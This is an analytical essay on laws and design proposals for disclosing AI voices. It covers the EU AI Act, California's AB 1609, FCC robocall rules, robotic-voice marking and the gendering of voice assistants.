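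A version of the second half of Walsh's law has applied across the European Union since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with AI. The European Commission explains how it reads the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

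The duty under Article 50(1) falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. It applies even if the service is free or the company is based outside Europe. A private customer who tells an agent to ring a restaurant has no such duty. That is sensible, because the company can see how the agent opens the call and the customer usually can't.

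The provider must tell everyone the system talks to, not just the customer who set it up, that it is an AI. It must do so by the time of each person's first interaction with the system. The European Commission specifically includes people who answer on behalf of a business, such as a waiter who picks up a restaurant's phone. If he hands the phone to his manager, the agent should tell her as well, although it may not detect that the speaker has changed.

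The European Commission expects a spoken statement at the beginning of a phone call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone can support the statement but can't replace it. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a digital watermark that the listener can't hear.

Calling the machine an "assistant" is also not enough, because the European Commission gives that word as an example of an ambiguous signal. Scott Huffman's proposed greeting, in which "the Google assistant" says it is calling "for a client", would therefore probably not be enough, while Gemini's "AI assistant" should be.

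Huffman's greeting is also weak because "a client" could be anyone. According to the European Commission, agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things must disclose the person they are acting for, so that it is clear who authorized them and who is accountable. The Commission doesn't specify whether a first name would be enough. Article 50(1) itself mentions only that people must know they are dealing with AI, so a company that wanted to ask ten shops for prices without naming its customer could challenge the Commission's reading in court.

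One clear notice is usually enough. The European Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as insurance, health advice or long conversations with a lonely user. It also wants providers to keep notices proportionate, because people stop noticing warnings they encounter everywhere.

A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks whether it is one or seems likely to be confused about it. Alex, the sample dental receptionist told to stay in role, would break this rule even after an honest greeting. So would Siri's answers to Walsh, if Apple still used them in Europe.

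A provider may skip the notice when it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that the other party is an AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt. It points out that people who know chatbots exist don't necessarily recognise one when they meet it, which is also an answer to Walsh's suggestion that society might outgrow the rule.

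The European Commission counts a robotic voice in favour of treating a system as obviously AI, and a human-sounding voice against it. But a company can't rely on the exception for obvious AI if its system is open to the general public, including children, elderly people and others to whom it would be less obvious that they are dealing with a machine. Even a system with a robotic voice would therefore have to identify itself as AI on most public phone lines. The examples of obvious AI are much narrower: a code-review chatbot available only to professional programmers, an appliance that talks only about its own functions, and characters in a single-player video game.

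Police are also exempt when the law authorises them to use an undercover AI, but an AI that answers a public line for reporting crimes must identify itself. Researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation don't have to disclose the AI beforehand. The article doesn't apply when a human agent only uses AI suggestions while talking to a customer, because the customer is not dealing directly with the AI. A service that uses both AI and human operators, as Duplex did, must disclose the AI's part.

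National authorities enforce the rule, and the EU's AI Office also enforces it for systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model. Anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies.

### California's two laws

California's bot law, which passed in 2018 and took effect in 2019, covers only some deceptive uses of bots. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), it applies to someone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. The person using the bot must also intend to mislead the other person about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. Someone who discloses the bot does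 not violate the law.

An online shop might not be breaking the law if its automated chat account, called Emma, hides that it is a bot but describes a coat accurately. The shop would be misleading the customer about what Emma is, but arguably not about the content of Emma's messages. The law also defines a bot as an automated online account, which is an awkward description of a voice on a telephone.

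In 2025 a member of the state assembly introduced AB 410, a bill that would have replaced these conditions with something closer to the European rule. It would have required bots to disclose what they were before interacting with anyone and to answer truthfully when asked. The bill did not get past the Senate Appropriations Committee.

The governor signed a different bill, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business may never represent its customer service chatbot as a human, and it must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled into thinking it is human. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent to deceive. But the law covers only customer service by businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally.

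The definition of "chatbot" covers any AI system that uses natural language and gives human-like responses, including one that talks. The business has to make the disclosure in the medium the chatbot uses, so a notice on a website isn't enough for a phone call.

In the EU, a provider must tell people they are dealing with a machine unless that is obvious, while under California's reasonable-person test a business must do so only if people are likely to be misled. An old-fashioned robotic phone menu could therefore go without an announcement in California, but in Europe its owner would have to show that there was almost no doubt it was a machine. With the best current voices, both tests should usually require an announcement.

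AB 1609 has exemptions that are hard to reconcile with the argument for disclosure. Hospitals are exempt when they use chatbots for patient care, appointments, billing or insurance, although the European Commission thinks health is one of the areas where people most need reminding that they are talking to a machine. The revenue threshold also exempts smaller companies, which can now buy the same lifelike voices as large ones.

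The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can bring a case. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a company's maximum penalty for 1,000 undisclosed calls could be $5,000 if a court treated them all as one violation, or $9,995,000 if it counted each call separately.

The rest of the law requires large businesses to give customers a simple way to ask for a person during business hours. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. This is close to Walsh's imagined message about pressing 1.

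### Federal law on robocalls

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the robocall law of 1991. The law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explained that companies may still use AI voices, under the same restrictions as other artificial or prerecorded ones. The headline of the FCC's announcement (2024), "FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal", had suggested a ban, which would have gone much further than California.

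The main restriction is consent. Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) explains that callers generally need a person's prior express consent before using an artificial voice on a home line, and that limits also apply to mobile numbers and emergency lines. For telemarketing, the consent must be in writing, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024). The restrictions still apply if a call centre has a live worker operate the artificial voice so that the worker seems to be speaking.

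This consent differs from what advocates of disclosure have in mind, because a customer gives it before the call, perhaps by ticking a box months earlier, and it doesn't oblige the caller to reveal that the voice is artificial. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) adds that every artificial-voice message must identify the caller at the beginning and provide a contact number. So a pharmacy whose customer has agreed to automated calls can use a lifelike voice, give its name and number, and never mention AI. The customer knows whom to hold responsible for the call but may think a pharmacist is speaking.

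The FCC (2024) proposed to close that gap with a rule requiring callers to tell people when a call is AI-generated. The American Association of Political Consultants (2024) called the rule overly broad and a financial burden on campaigns, noting that its definition of an AI-generated call covered any technology used to produce an artificial or prerecorded voice. The objection to the rule's breadth has some merit, because a recording of a real candidate doesn't mislead people about who is speaking the way a conversational machine does.

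The privacy group EPIC, which supported disclosure, drew a distinction that partly answers the objection. If a call only gives the time of a medical appointment, it makes no difference to the patient whether the voice is AI or a recording. EPIC wanted special rules for interactive AI and for clones of a particular person's voice. The argument from false belief supports this distinction, since people have little to get wrong about a message they can't answer.

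No federal law appears to require callers to disclose that a voice is AI. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that a pending bill, the QUIET Act, would create such a duty for robocalls that imitate humans. Congress had held no hearings specifically on robocalls that session. Two senators proposed in 2025 to require call-centre agents to disclose whether they are AI, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the federal efforts as unsuccessful so far.

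In the most recent dispute, Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC on 31 August 2026 to let political groups call mobile phones with artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, without prior consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited comments until October and limited the request to noncommercial political calls.

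Club for Growth argued that the current rules restrict free speech and that AI voices would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) quotes Club for Growth's president, David McIntosh, who compared political calls with the messages companies may already send about deliveries and doctors' appointments. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Opponents also pointed to the 2024 calls that used a voice clone of President Biden to suggest that New Hampshire voters skip the primary.

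McIntosh's comparison would be stronger if the petition offered disclosure in exchange for the waiver. People have more reason to wonder who is speaking when they get an unexpected political call than when they get a delivery update, and the waiver would remove the need for their advance consent without requiring callers to disclose that the voice is a machine's. On 20 October, two weeks before the elections, EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reported that the FCC had no plans to issue an order on the petition.

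### A table in Paris and a table in Los Angeles

Suppose a tourist named Claire asks her calling agent to book dinner in Paris on Friday and in Los Angeles a week later. The agent is made by an American company with annual revenue of $2 billion. It asks each restaurant in a lifelike voice for a table for two under the name Claire, without disclosing that it is a machine. Both restaurants take the booking.

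In Paris the company, not Claire, has broken Article 50(1), because the duty falls on the provider. The AI Act applies even though the company is American, since it covers foreign providers when people in the EU receive their systems' output. The European Commission makes some allowance for incidental or unforeseeable use, but a company that lets its agent dial French numbers can foresee that people in France will answer.

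The company also can't claim it was obvious that the caller was a machine, because the voice sounded human. Giving Claire's name doesn't help much, as the waiter will think he is speaking to Claire. He could complain to the French authorities. The maximum fine would be about $60 million, or 3% of the company's revenue, but fines must be proportionate, and one booking would not justify a fine anywhere near that size.

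In Los Angeles the company has probably broken no disclosure law. The 2019 bot law covers only online bots used with intent to deceive someone about the content of the communication, and the agent made a genuine booking by phone. AB 1609 wouldn't apply even after 1 January, although the company is four times the threshold size. It regulates chatbots that a business uses to serve its own customers, and the agent called the restaurant on a customer's behalf, so the woman who answers the phone is not the company's customer.

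Federal robocall law gives her little more protection. The Congressional Research Service explains that the law protects businesses mainly from automated calls to their mobile phones, so a call to the restaurant's landline needs no consent. The rule that callers must identify themselves might apply if a two-way conversation counts as a "message", but the agent could follow it without mentioning AI.

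If the restaurant takes bookings on a mobile, the company may need its consent, but could argue that the restaurant consented by publishing the number. It is unclear whether a single call counts as a robocall. The Congressional Research Service thinks that a targeted call in a cloned voice would not count unless the caller used an automatic dialler. But the statute, as Orrick quotes it, restricts calls made with such a dialler "or an artificial or prerecorded voice", which suggests that the voice alone is enough.

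AB 1609 would apply if the roles were reversed. If Claire lived in California and called a restaurant chain with $600 million in revenue, and a lifelike AI answered, the chain would have to tell her she was talking to an AI.

| Call | Must the machine identify itself as AI? | Who has the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Claire's agent rings a restaurant in Paris | Yes | The company that provides the agent |
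| Claire's agent rings a landline at a restaurant in Los Angeles | Probably not | Nobody |
| A Californian rings a chain with $600 million in revenue, and a lifelike AI answers | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | The chain |
| A Californian rings a single small restaurant, and a lifelike AI answers | Not under AB 1609 | Nobody |

AB 1609 would add no protection for the receptionists in Google's 2018 demonstration. In California, people in their position rely mostly on the calling company's own policy, such as Google's promise that year to build in disclosure.

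### Objections to AB 1609

The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed ten organisations in favour of the bill, nearly all of them unions, and 22 against, including associations of banks, insurers and technology companies. The Communications Workers of America, whose members include call-centre staff, sponsored the bill. Supporters argued that chatbots often fail to understand complicated problems and trap people in loops, and that companies use them to replace qualified staff. These are arguments for access to humans rather than for disclosure, since a chatbot that announces itself can be just as useless.

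The internet companies' association InternetWorks, whose opposing arguments the committee quoted, also focused on human support. It objected that the bill would treat a free app, a paid subscription and an online marketplace alike. It said a company that offered a chatbot to even a few users might have to provide costly human support to all its users, and might replace the chatbot with a static help page instead. It also argued that time limits would push staff to finish calls quickly instead of solving problems, and that phone support can be less secure than online tools for checking customers' identity.

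The text of the law addresses some of these concerns. In GovBuddy's copy, the definition of services excludes those with a free option, and companies without phone support don't have to create it. A business can offer an appointment instead of connecting a customer within 15 minutes, and it meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable methods. The concern about rushed staff is harder to dismiss, because a company can meet a limit on waiting times without solving customers' problems.

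None of these complaints is a reason to let a chatbot pass as human. Businesses could object to disclosure itself, because customers may hang up or lose patience once they hear that they are talking to an AI. AB 1609 makes disclosure more expensive, since a customer who hears the announcement can ask for a human, and the company then has to find one. But a company that saves money because customers don't realise they should ask for a person is profiting from their false belief that they are already talking to one. Experiments on disclosure examine how many customers hang up or lose patience.

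Libertarians can object that the state shouldn't decide how a company greets its callers. On this view, customers who dislike unannounced machines can switch to a competitor that announces them, and companies will learn to disclose without a law. That argument works for faults customers can see, such as long waits, so it is stronger against the 15-minute rule than against disclosure. Customers can't punish a company for a deception they never notice, and a receptionist who answers a call from someone else's agent can't avoid it by switching companies.

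## The case for a voice that sounds like a machine

Even if a law requires calling agents to say they are machines, the listener still relies on one sentence at the start of the call. A receptionist may miss that sentence or forget it ten minutes into a conversation that feels ordinary, and a colleague who takes over the call may never hear it.

People who want machines to sound like machines also doubt that knowing a voice is artificial is enough to keep listeners from treating it like a person. Knowing probably wasn't enough for Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, though his chatbot ELIZA communicated only in text. People learned whom to trust by dealing with other people. When a human voice sounds concerned, the speaker is usually at least a little concerned, but a company can give the same tone to software that sells insurance.

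An artificial-sounding voice lets people who miss the announcement hear that they are talking to a machine. The sound lasts as long as the machine is talking, so a colleague who takes over the phone can hear it, as can someone who doesn't understand the language of the greeting. It is less clear that the sound would also break people's habit of treating a voice as a person.

Travis Korte compared a robotic voice to the odorant in natural gas. The gas has no smell, so suppliers add one so that people notice leaks without checking for them. The comparison explains well why a warning should reach people who aren't paying attention. But people would hear the robotic voice every time the assistant worked properly, while they smell the odorant only when something has gone wrong.

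### The ring modulator

The most specific proposal comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, in an essay that IEEE Spectrum published in early 2025 and Schneier reprinted on Schneier on Security as *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*. They wanted a mark that works in any language and culture, that listeners can recognise from one second of sound, and that doesn't limit what the AI can say. They propose that all talking AIs and robots use a ring modulator, an effect that sound engineers have used for decades to make actors sound like robots.

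A ring modulator multiplies two signals together at every instant. One is the voice and the other is a steady tone called the carrier. Suppose the voice is as simple as possible, a pure tone of 200 Hz (200 vibrations a second), and the carrier is 50 Hz. A rule from school trigonometry gives the result:

cos(2π × 200t) × cos(2π × 50t) = ½ cos(2π × 150t) + ½ cos(2π × 250t)

The output is two tones, one at the difference of the two frequencies (150 Hz) and one at their sum (250 Hz). Each is half as strong as the original tone, which has disappeared.

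A real voice contains many tones at once. A woman speaking at a pitch of 200 Hz also produces tones at 400, 600 and 800 Hz, and listeners hear them all as one note because they are multiples of 200. Modulation with a 50 Hz carrier turns them into tones at 150, 250, 350, 450 Hz and so on, none of which is a multiple of 200. If her pitch rises to 210 Hz, the new tones are at 160, 260, 370 and 470 Hz, which are unevenly spaced. Vocal cords don't normally produce such a pattern, and listeners tend to hear it as metallic.

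Schneier and Raghavan suggest a carrier of 30 to 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%. They don't define the percentage, but it could mean a blend of 80% untouched voice and 20% modulated voice. The 200 Hz tone would then keep 80% of its original strength, with a tone at 10% on either side of it, which means the volume would flutter between 60% and 100% fifty times a second.

Schneier and Raghavan demonstrated the ring modulator effect on a podcast that Google's NotebookLM had written and voiced about their essay. One version used a 30 Hz carrier at 25%, and another used it at 40%. This took only a 50-line program, which Anthropic's Claude wrote for them. In the 1960s, an actor voiced the Daleks, the robotic villains of the BBC series *Doctor Who*, through a ring modulator set to around 30 Hz. Schneier and Raghavan rely on that history because they think people everywhere already associate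 the sound with robots.

They also write that the effect doesn't make speech any less intelligible, but they didn't test this. Acoustics partly supports the claim. The lowest formant is several hundred hertz higher in "ah" than in "ee", and moving each tone by 30 to 80 Hz blurs the formants slightly but leaves them roughly where they were. A mild setting also keeps most of the original voice. Even so, a person with poor hearing might not be able to follow the result on a noisy phone line.

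### Voices that fit the machine

Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, reached a similar conclusion without starting from deception. In *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (2019), he tried to explain why owners of devices like the Amazon Echo use so little of what the devices can do. They tend to fall back on fixed phrases and a few uses that work for them. He describes a "habitability gap", in which a voice system becomes less usable as it becomes more flexible.

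Part of his explanation is that a human-like voice leads users to overestimate how much the device understands. Someone who hears a fluent adult voice may ask the device to move Thursday's dinner to whichever evening the babysitter is free. When the request fails, they go back to setting timers. A simpler voice would have led them to expect less.

Moore connects this to the uncanny valley. In his mathematical model of it, people feel uneasy when different cues point to different categories, such as a human voice from something that plainly isn't human. He concludes that a device's looks, voice, behaviour and intelligence should all match, and that the weakest should set the level for the rest. The pitch and resonance of the voice should suit the device's size, its timbre should suit the material, and the device's sentences should be no more complicated than those it can understand. For example,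 a small plastic speaker would have a small, slightly plastic-sounding voice and speak in short sentences.

This is a position paper without an experiment, and the habitability gap has other possible causes. People may stick to timers because nobody told them what else the speaker could do. Moore's rule also becomes less restrictive as machines improve, unlike Schneier and Raghavan's. A current assistant could probably handle the babysitter example, so Moore's rule would allow it a more human voice than the Echo of 2019. The rule wouldn't yet allow a fully human voice, because it matches the voice to the machine's weakest ability, and the best voice models still handle the timing of conversation badly.

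### Counterfeit people

In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AIs that pass as human "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*). He wanted laws against making them or passing them along, much like those against counterfeit money.

He argued that even if people learn to expose the fakes, they will trust each other less, because any stranger might be fake. Those who keep listening will be open to manipulation by whoever controls the machines, while those who stop will become passive and ignorant. Neither group, he thought, can give the informed consent that democracy needs. He added that these machines, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.

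The blog Philosophical Disquisitions reduces Dennett's essay to a short argument: whatever risks destroying democracy or freedom should be outlawed, counterfeit people risk destroying both, so they should be outlawed. The first premise is too broad, since it would also outlaw television, which is a risk to democracy in the wrong hands. The second is more plausible for a million fake voters than for a machine that books a haircut. Dennett could answer that the haircut call also does some damage, because a receptionist who has been fooled once will have doubts about the next human caller.

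Some readers of Daily Nous thought the essay contradicted Dennett's own philosophy. He had long argued that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs whenever doing so helps to predict what it will do, and treating a counterfeit person as real often does help. Another reader replied that whether a machine has beliefs is a separate question from whether it may pass as a human, which seems right. Dennett could have granted that a calling agent believes the salon opens at nine and still wanted it to say that it was a machine.

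Dennett objected to deception, so his argument doesn't apply when a patient knows throughout that the warm voice explaining her test results is an AI. Other critics object to humanising design even when it deceives nobody. In *Xenomorphic Design Could Redefine Patient-Facing Medical AI* (2025), Milford, Herger and colleagues argue that medical AI should not imitate clinicians at all, because imitation confuses roles and raises the prospect of replacing care that only humans can give. They prefer a "xenomorphic" design, which presents the system as an openly non-human helper.

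Schneier and Raghavan write that an AI cannot be a friend, however people treat it, which is an objection to humanising machines. But their remedy only tells listeners that they are hearing a machine. A companion app that said "I missed you today" through a ring modulator would meet their standard. Commenters on Schneier on Security noticed that sound is only part of the problem, and one proposed banning machines from saying "I". Another pointed out that a call-centre worker isn't a customer's friend either and also follows an employer's agenda, which is true, though a worker can refuse to read out a lie.

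### Does a robotic voice have less influence?

If a human-sounding voice makes people trust a machine more than it deserves, they should follow its advice more readily than the same advice in a robotic voice. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online experiment in German with 81 people. Each participant read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation from an AI and chose again. The recommendation matched their first choice in four cases and differed from it in the other four.

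Each participant heard one voice for four cases and another for the rest. The human-like voice came from a recent neural system and included breaths and hesitations such as "ähm". For the machine-like voice, the researchers lowered the pitch of an ordinary synthetic voice and slowed it slightly to make it sound flat. Both voices read the same recommendations.

Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The voice made no measurable difference to these rates, to participants' confidence or to how long they took to decide. Agreement raised confidence by about one point more than contradiction did, and the data rule out a difference between the voices of more than about a third of a point. For changes of diagnosis, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large difference, because hardly anyone changed their diagnosis after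 the AI agreed with them.

This counts against the claim that a robotic voice protects people from bad advice once they know an AI is giving it. But the test was limited. Participants rated even the human-like voice as fairly artificial, 85% of them were under 35, and the illnesses were not their own. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Dubiel and colleagues in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices between identical options. Everyone in the new experiment knew they were hearing an AI, so it can't show what a marked voice would do for a receptionist who doesn't know.

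Participants found the machine-like voice less pleasant, less trustworthy and harder to understand than the human-like one, though equally competent. The machine-like voice was a flattened one, and a ring-modulated voice might do better or worse.

### Objections to marking the voice

Schneier and Raghavan concede that fraudsters will not use a ring modulator, but they expect most synthetic speech to come from the voice services of a few large companies, which could add the effect for all their customers. One of Schneier's readers compared the idea to the "evil bit", an old joke among network engineers about requiring attackers to label their data as malicious.

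Another reader made the more serious point that marking honest machines could make dishonest ones more convincing. Suppose that out of 100 human-sounding calls to a business, 60 come from people, 38 from honest calling agents and 2 from fraudsters' machines. If all the honest agents adopt the effect, 62 calls still sound human, and 60 of those come from people. Someone who hears a human voice can then be 97% sure that the caller is a person, up from 60%. That helps her on nearly every call, but it also gives her less reason to suspect the two fraudulent ones. A marking rule would therefore have to come with advice not to treat an unmarked voice as proof that a caller who wants money is human.

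A dishonest company could also remove the effect. If the strength setting blends the altered voice with the original, the volume never falls to zero at settings below 50%, which include both published samples. Someone who knows the exact frequency and timing of the flutter could then divide it out and recover nearly the original voice. Few fraudsters would bother, since they can download a voice model that never adds the effect. But removing it has to be done deliberately, and a prosecutor could use that as evidence of intent. Dennett wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling such marks.

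A person can pass as a machine just as easily by speaking through a ring modulator, which makes a voice sound robotic. The Meta employee who shared private information with Muse wrongly thought that only software would handle it. That mistake would have been even harder to notice if a contractor had spoken in a robotic voice.

Some listeners found the samples hard to understand, contrary to the claim about intelligibility. A reader whose hearing was "just bad enough" found the 40% version almost too garbled to follow. Another warned that ring modulation makes listening more tiring for everyone and understanding nearly impossible for some people with hearing problems. A third found it painful through headphones. Several said the voices sounded like a bad connection rather than a robot. These are a handful of volunteers on a blog, but the last complaint counts against a proposal that relies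 on listeners instantly recognizing a machine. Scott Huffman feared that people would hang up on a robotic voice, and they have even more reason to hang up on one that sounds like a bad connection.

Schneier and Raghavan reply that the industry should test different settings and agree on a good balance, and that people will soon learn what the sound means. Some readers suggested marks that are easier on the ear, such as making the voice less expressive than an ordinary speaker's, but some people already talk like that. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used recordings of the kind of calls scammers make, listeners often took emotionally restrained human speakers for machines and expressive AI voices for people. A ring modulator would be a clearer mark because no one naturally sounds like that.

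The hardest objection to answer concerns people who cannot speak and use a device that reads out what they type. They write the words themselves, so a rule for "talking AIs" shouldn't cover them. But if a voice company marks everything its software produces, it will mark their speech too. A man who types his order to a pizzeria would then sound just like the bots that the staff have learned to hang up on. Even if such devices are exempt, he may have an older one that sounds robotic anyway, and people who assume that every robotic voice is a machine will treat him as one.

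If such users could switch the mark off, the company would need a way to identify them, and the easier it made switching off, the more tempting it would be for everyone else. A spoken announcement avoids this problem, because the device can open the call by explaining that a person is typing. An interpreter program could do the same for someone who doesn't speak the local language.

### Marks people can't hear

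China has chosen a middle course between an announcement and a permanently robotic voice. Its labelling standard, in force since September 2025, requires AI-generated audio to carry either a spoken label or the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the label may come at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle. For voice assistants and automated customer service, the beginning and end refer to "a round of interaction". A customer will hear the label repeatedly if a round is a single question and answer, but perhaps only once if it is the whole call.

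The rhythm doesn't change the voice, so it shouldn't make the words harder to follow, and it doesn't depend on language. But few people will recognise Morse for "AI" without being taught, while many have heard a robot voice in a film.

The European Commission published the final version of the European Union's voluntary code of practice in June, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* (2026). The code provides for a spoken disclaimer on audio, repeated in longer formats, which partly addresses the complaint that people miss or forget a single notice.

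An inaudible watermark is a pattern that voice-generating software hides in the sound, too faint to hear but detectable by other software. The AI Act requires machine-readable marks in addition to informing people. According to the law firm Reed Smith, generative systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add them. China's standard makes audio watermarks optional but requires a label in the file's metadata.

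| Mark | When a listener can notice it | What the listener needs | Effect on the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken announcement | While it is being said | To understand the language | None |
| Morse rhythm | Each time it plays | To know the code | None |
| Ring modulator | Whenever the machine speaks | To recognise the sound as robotic | Metallic, and harder for some to follow |
| Inaudible watermark | Only when a device detects it | A device with a detector | None that people can hear |

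A watermark can help a platform check uploaded recordings or an investigator trace a voice clone to its source, but on its own it doesn't help a waiter answering the phone. Dennett's plan would address this by having manufacturers of phones, computers and televisions install software that detects the hidden mark and interrupts with a warning. He modelled it on the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that many photocopiers detect and will not copy.

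Such a warning could stay on the screen for the whole call, in the waiter's language, while the voice stayed pleasant and clear. Speech from a device that a person types into could carry a different mark from a calling agent's speech. But the pattern would have to survive the compression that phone networks apply to speech, nearly every manufacturer would have to cooperate, and a restaurant with an old landline handset would still get no warning.

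## The case against female and gendered voices

One group of critics objects that technology companies gave their assistants female voices and names and then sold them as obedient helpers. These critics care more about whether a voice sounds female than whether it sounds like a machine. A ring modulator makes a voice metallic, but listeners could probably still hear it as a woman's. Disclosure doesn't address the objection either, because people who tell Alexa to turn off the lights already know that it isn't a person.

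The best-known statement of this criticism is *I'd Blush If I Could*, by West, Kraut and Chew (2019). UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, prepared the report for a partnership that promotes women in technology. Most of it is about teaching digital skills to women and girls, but the last part is about voice assistants. The title comes from that part and was Siri's answer to users who called it a bitch.

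In many countries, Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana together then handled more than 90% of conversations with machines. All four had launched with only a female voice. Siri gained a full male option in 2013 and Google Assistant in 2017, but Alexa and Cortana still had no male voice in early 2019. Siri's default voice was female in 17 of its 21 languages; the exceptions were Arabic, British English, Dutch and French. In a wider sample of 70 assistants, more than two-thirds had only female voices.

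The companies also gave their assistants feminine characters. Microsoft named Cortana after an AI that appears as an unclothed woman in the video game *Halo*. Google chose a neutral name, but its designers imagined the Assistant as a young woman from Colorado who had won a children's quiz show and liked kayaking.

In 2017 Leah Fessler, a journalist at Quartz, tested how the four assistants responded to insults and sexual remarks. Most replies were evasive or joking, and Alexa thanked her for the feedback. Siri told users to stop only after they had repeated a remark such as "you're hot" eight times in a row. Sexual remarks are common. Robin Labs, which makes assistants for drivers, classed at least 5% of its conversations as sexually explicit.

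### From commands to expectations

West and colleagues argue that voice assistants with female voices can change how people treat women. An assistant obeys every command, however rude, and its owner may give it dozens a day. If it always answers in a woman's voice, the owner may come to associate women with obedience and expect it from them.

Safiya Noble, who studies technology and society, argues that barking commands such as "find", "call" or "order" at a female voice teaches people, and children in particular, that women and girls should respond on demand. She calls these commands "powerful socialization tools". Calvin Lai, who researches unconscious bias, says such associations grow with repetition. He expects people who learn to equate women with assistants to penalise women who don't behave like assistants.

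Some parents worried that children would become rude if they could give a machine orders without saying "please". In 2018 Amazon introduced a children's speaker that could be set to ignore impolite commands. This setting may improve a child's manners, but Noble could reply that the child still learns to expect obedience from a woman's voice.

The argument is plausible, but West and colleagues don't show that it is true. A child who orders Alexa about also has a mother and teachers who say no, and the report has no data on which influences the child more. West and colleagues recommend studying whether gendered assistants change how people behave online and offline, so they evidently didn't consider the question settled. Experiments have since tested parts of the claim.

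Some of the report's other evidence is weaker. It cites a survey by the software company LivePerson in which 8.3% of respondents said they could name a female leader in technology. Only half of them gave a name, and a quarter of the names given were Siri or Alexa. That is about one respondent in a hundred, and some of them may have been joking, but West and colleagues take the result to mean that people mistake assistants for women in technology.

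The sociologists Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy, who wrote *The Smart Wife* (2020), are more concerned with the assistant's job. According to The Conversation's summary, they argue that companies developed assistants to do "wifework", the domestic duties that wives have traditionally done. An assistant keeps the shopping list, reminds people of dentist's appointments and wakes the household. With a man's voice, it would still be designed as a substitute for a wife. Even if real wives benefit when a machine takes over these chores, a household that treats them as work for a female-sounding helper may be no closer to sharing the rest of the housework.

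### Three complaints and their remedies

Critics often combine three complaints that need different remedies. Suppose a boy shouts at the kitchen speaker, "Play my song, stupid", and a female voice answers, "Sorry! Here it comes."

One critic may object that the speaker came with a woman's voice, which the manufacturer could fix by asking buyers to choose one. Another may object that the assistant apologizes, and would be satisfied by a firmer reply, even in the same voice. A third may think that a machine shouldn't have a gender at all. That critic would be satisfied only by a gender-ambiguous voice, designed so that listeners don't reliably hear it as male or female, or by a product that doesn't imitate people.

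However, designers can't treat the voice and the script as completely independent. West and colleagues report that scripts for male voices tend to use exact quantities, such as "five", while scripts for female voices use vaguer ones, such as "a few", and more personal pronouns. People in focus groups found a male voice reading a female script unsettling and untrustworthy. A company that changes only the voice might therefore mistake its customers' dislike of the mismatch for a dislike of male assistants.

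Charles Hannon, who studies how voice interfaces signal status, suggests that female assistants use language people associate with higher status and more complex thinking. He points out that women use "I" and related words more often than men, and that people of either sex use them more when they have lower status in a relationship. An assistant that says "I'm sorry, I think I didn't get that" therefore sounds both feminine and subordinate.

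### Rewriting the replies

Replies to abuse were the easiest thing to change. After Fessler's article, about 17,000 people signed a petition asking companies to make their bots push back against sexual harassment. By April 2019, Siri answered the insult in the report's title with "I don't know how to respond to that." Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* describes a repeat of Fessler's test in July 2020. The table shows how the assistants answered "You're a bitch" in both tests.

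| Assistant | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | "I'd blush if I could" (among other replies) | "I won't respond to that" |
| Alexa | "Well, thanks for the feedback" | A dismissive noise |
| Cortana | "Well, that's not going to get us anywhere" | "Moving on" |
| Google Assistant | "My apologies, I don't understand" | "Please don't talk to me that way" |

West and colleagues had asked for flat answers such as "no" or "that is not appropriate". By that standard, only Google's new reply makes clear that the user has done something wrong, while the others mostly end the conversation. The companies had removed the flirting, though Alexa still said "Thanks" when a user called it pretty.

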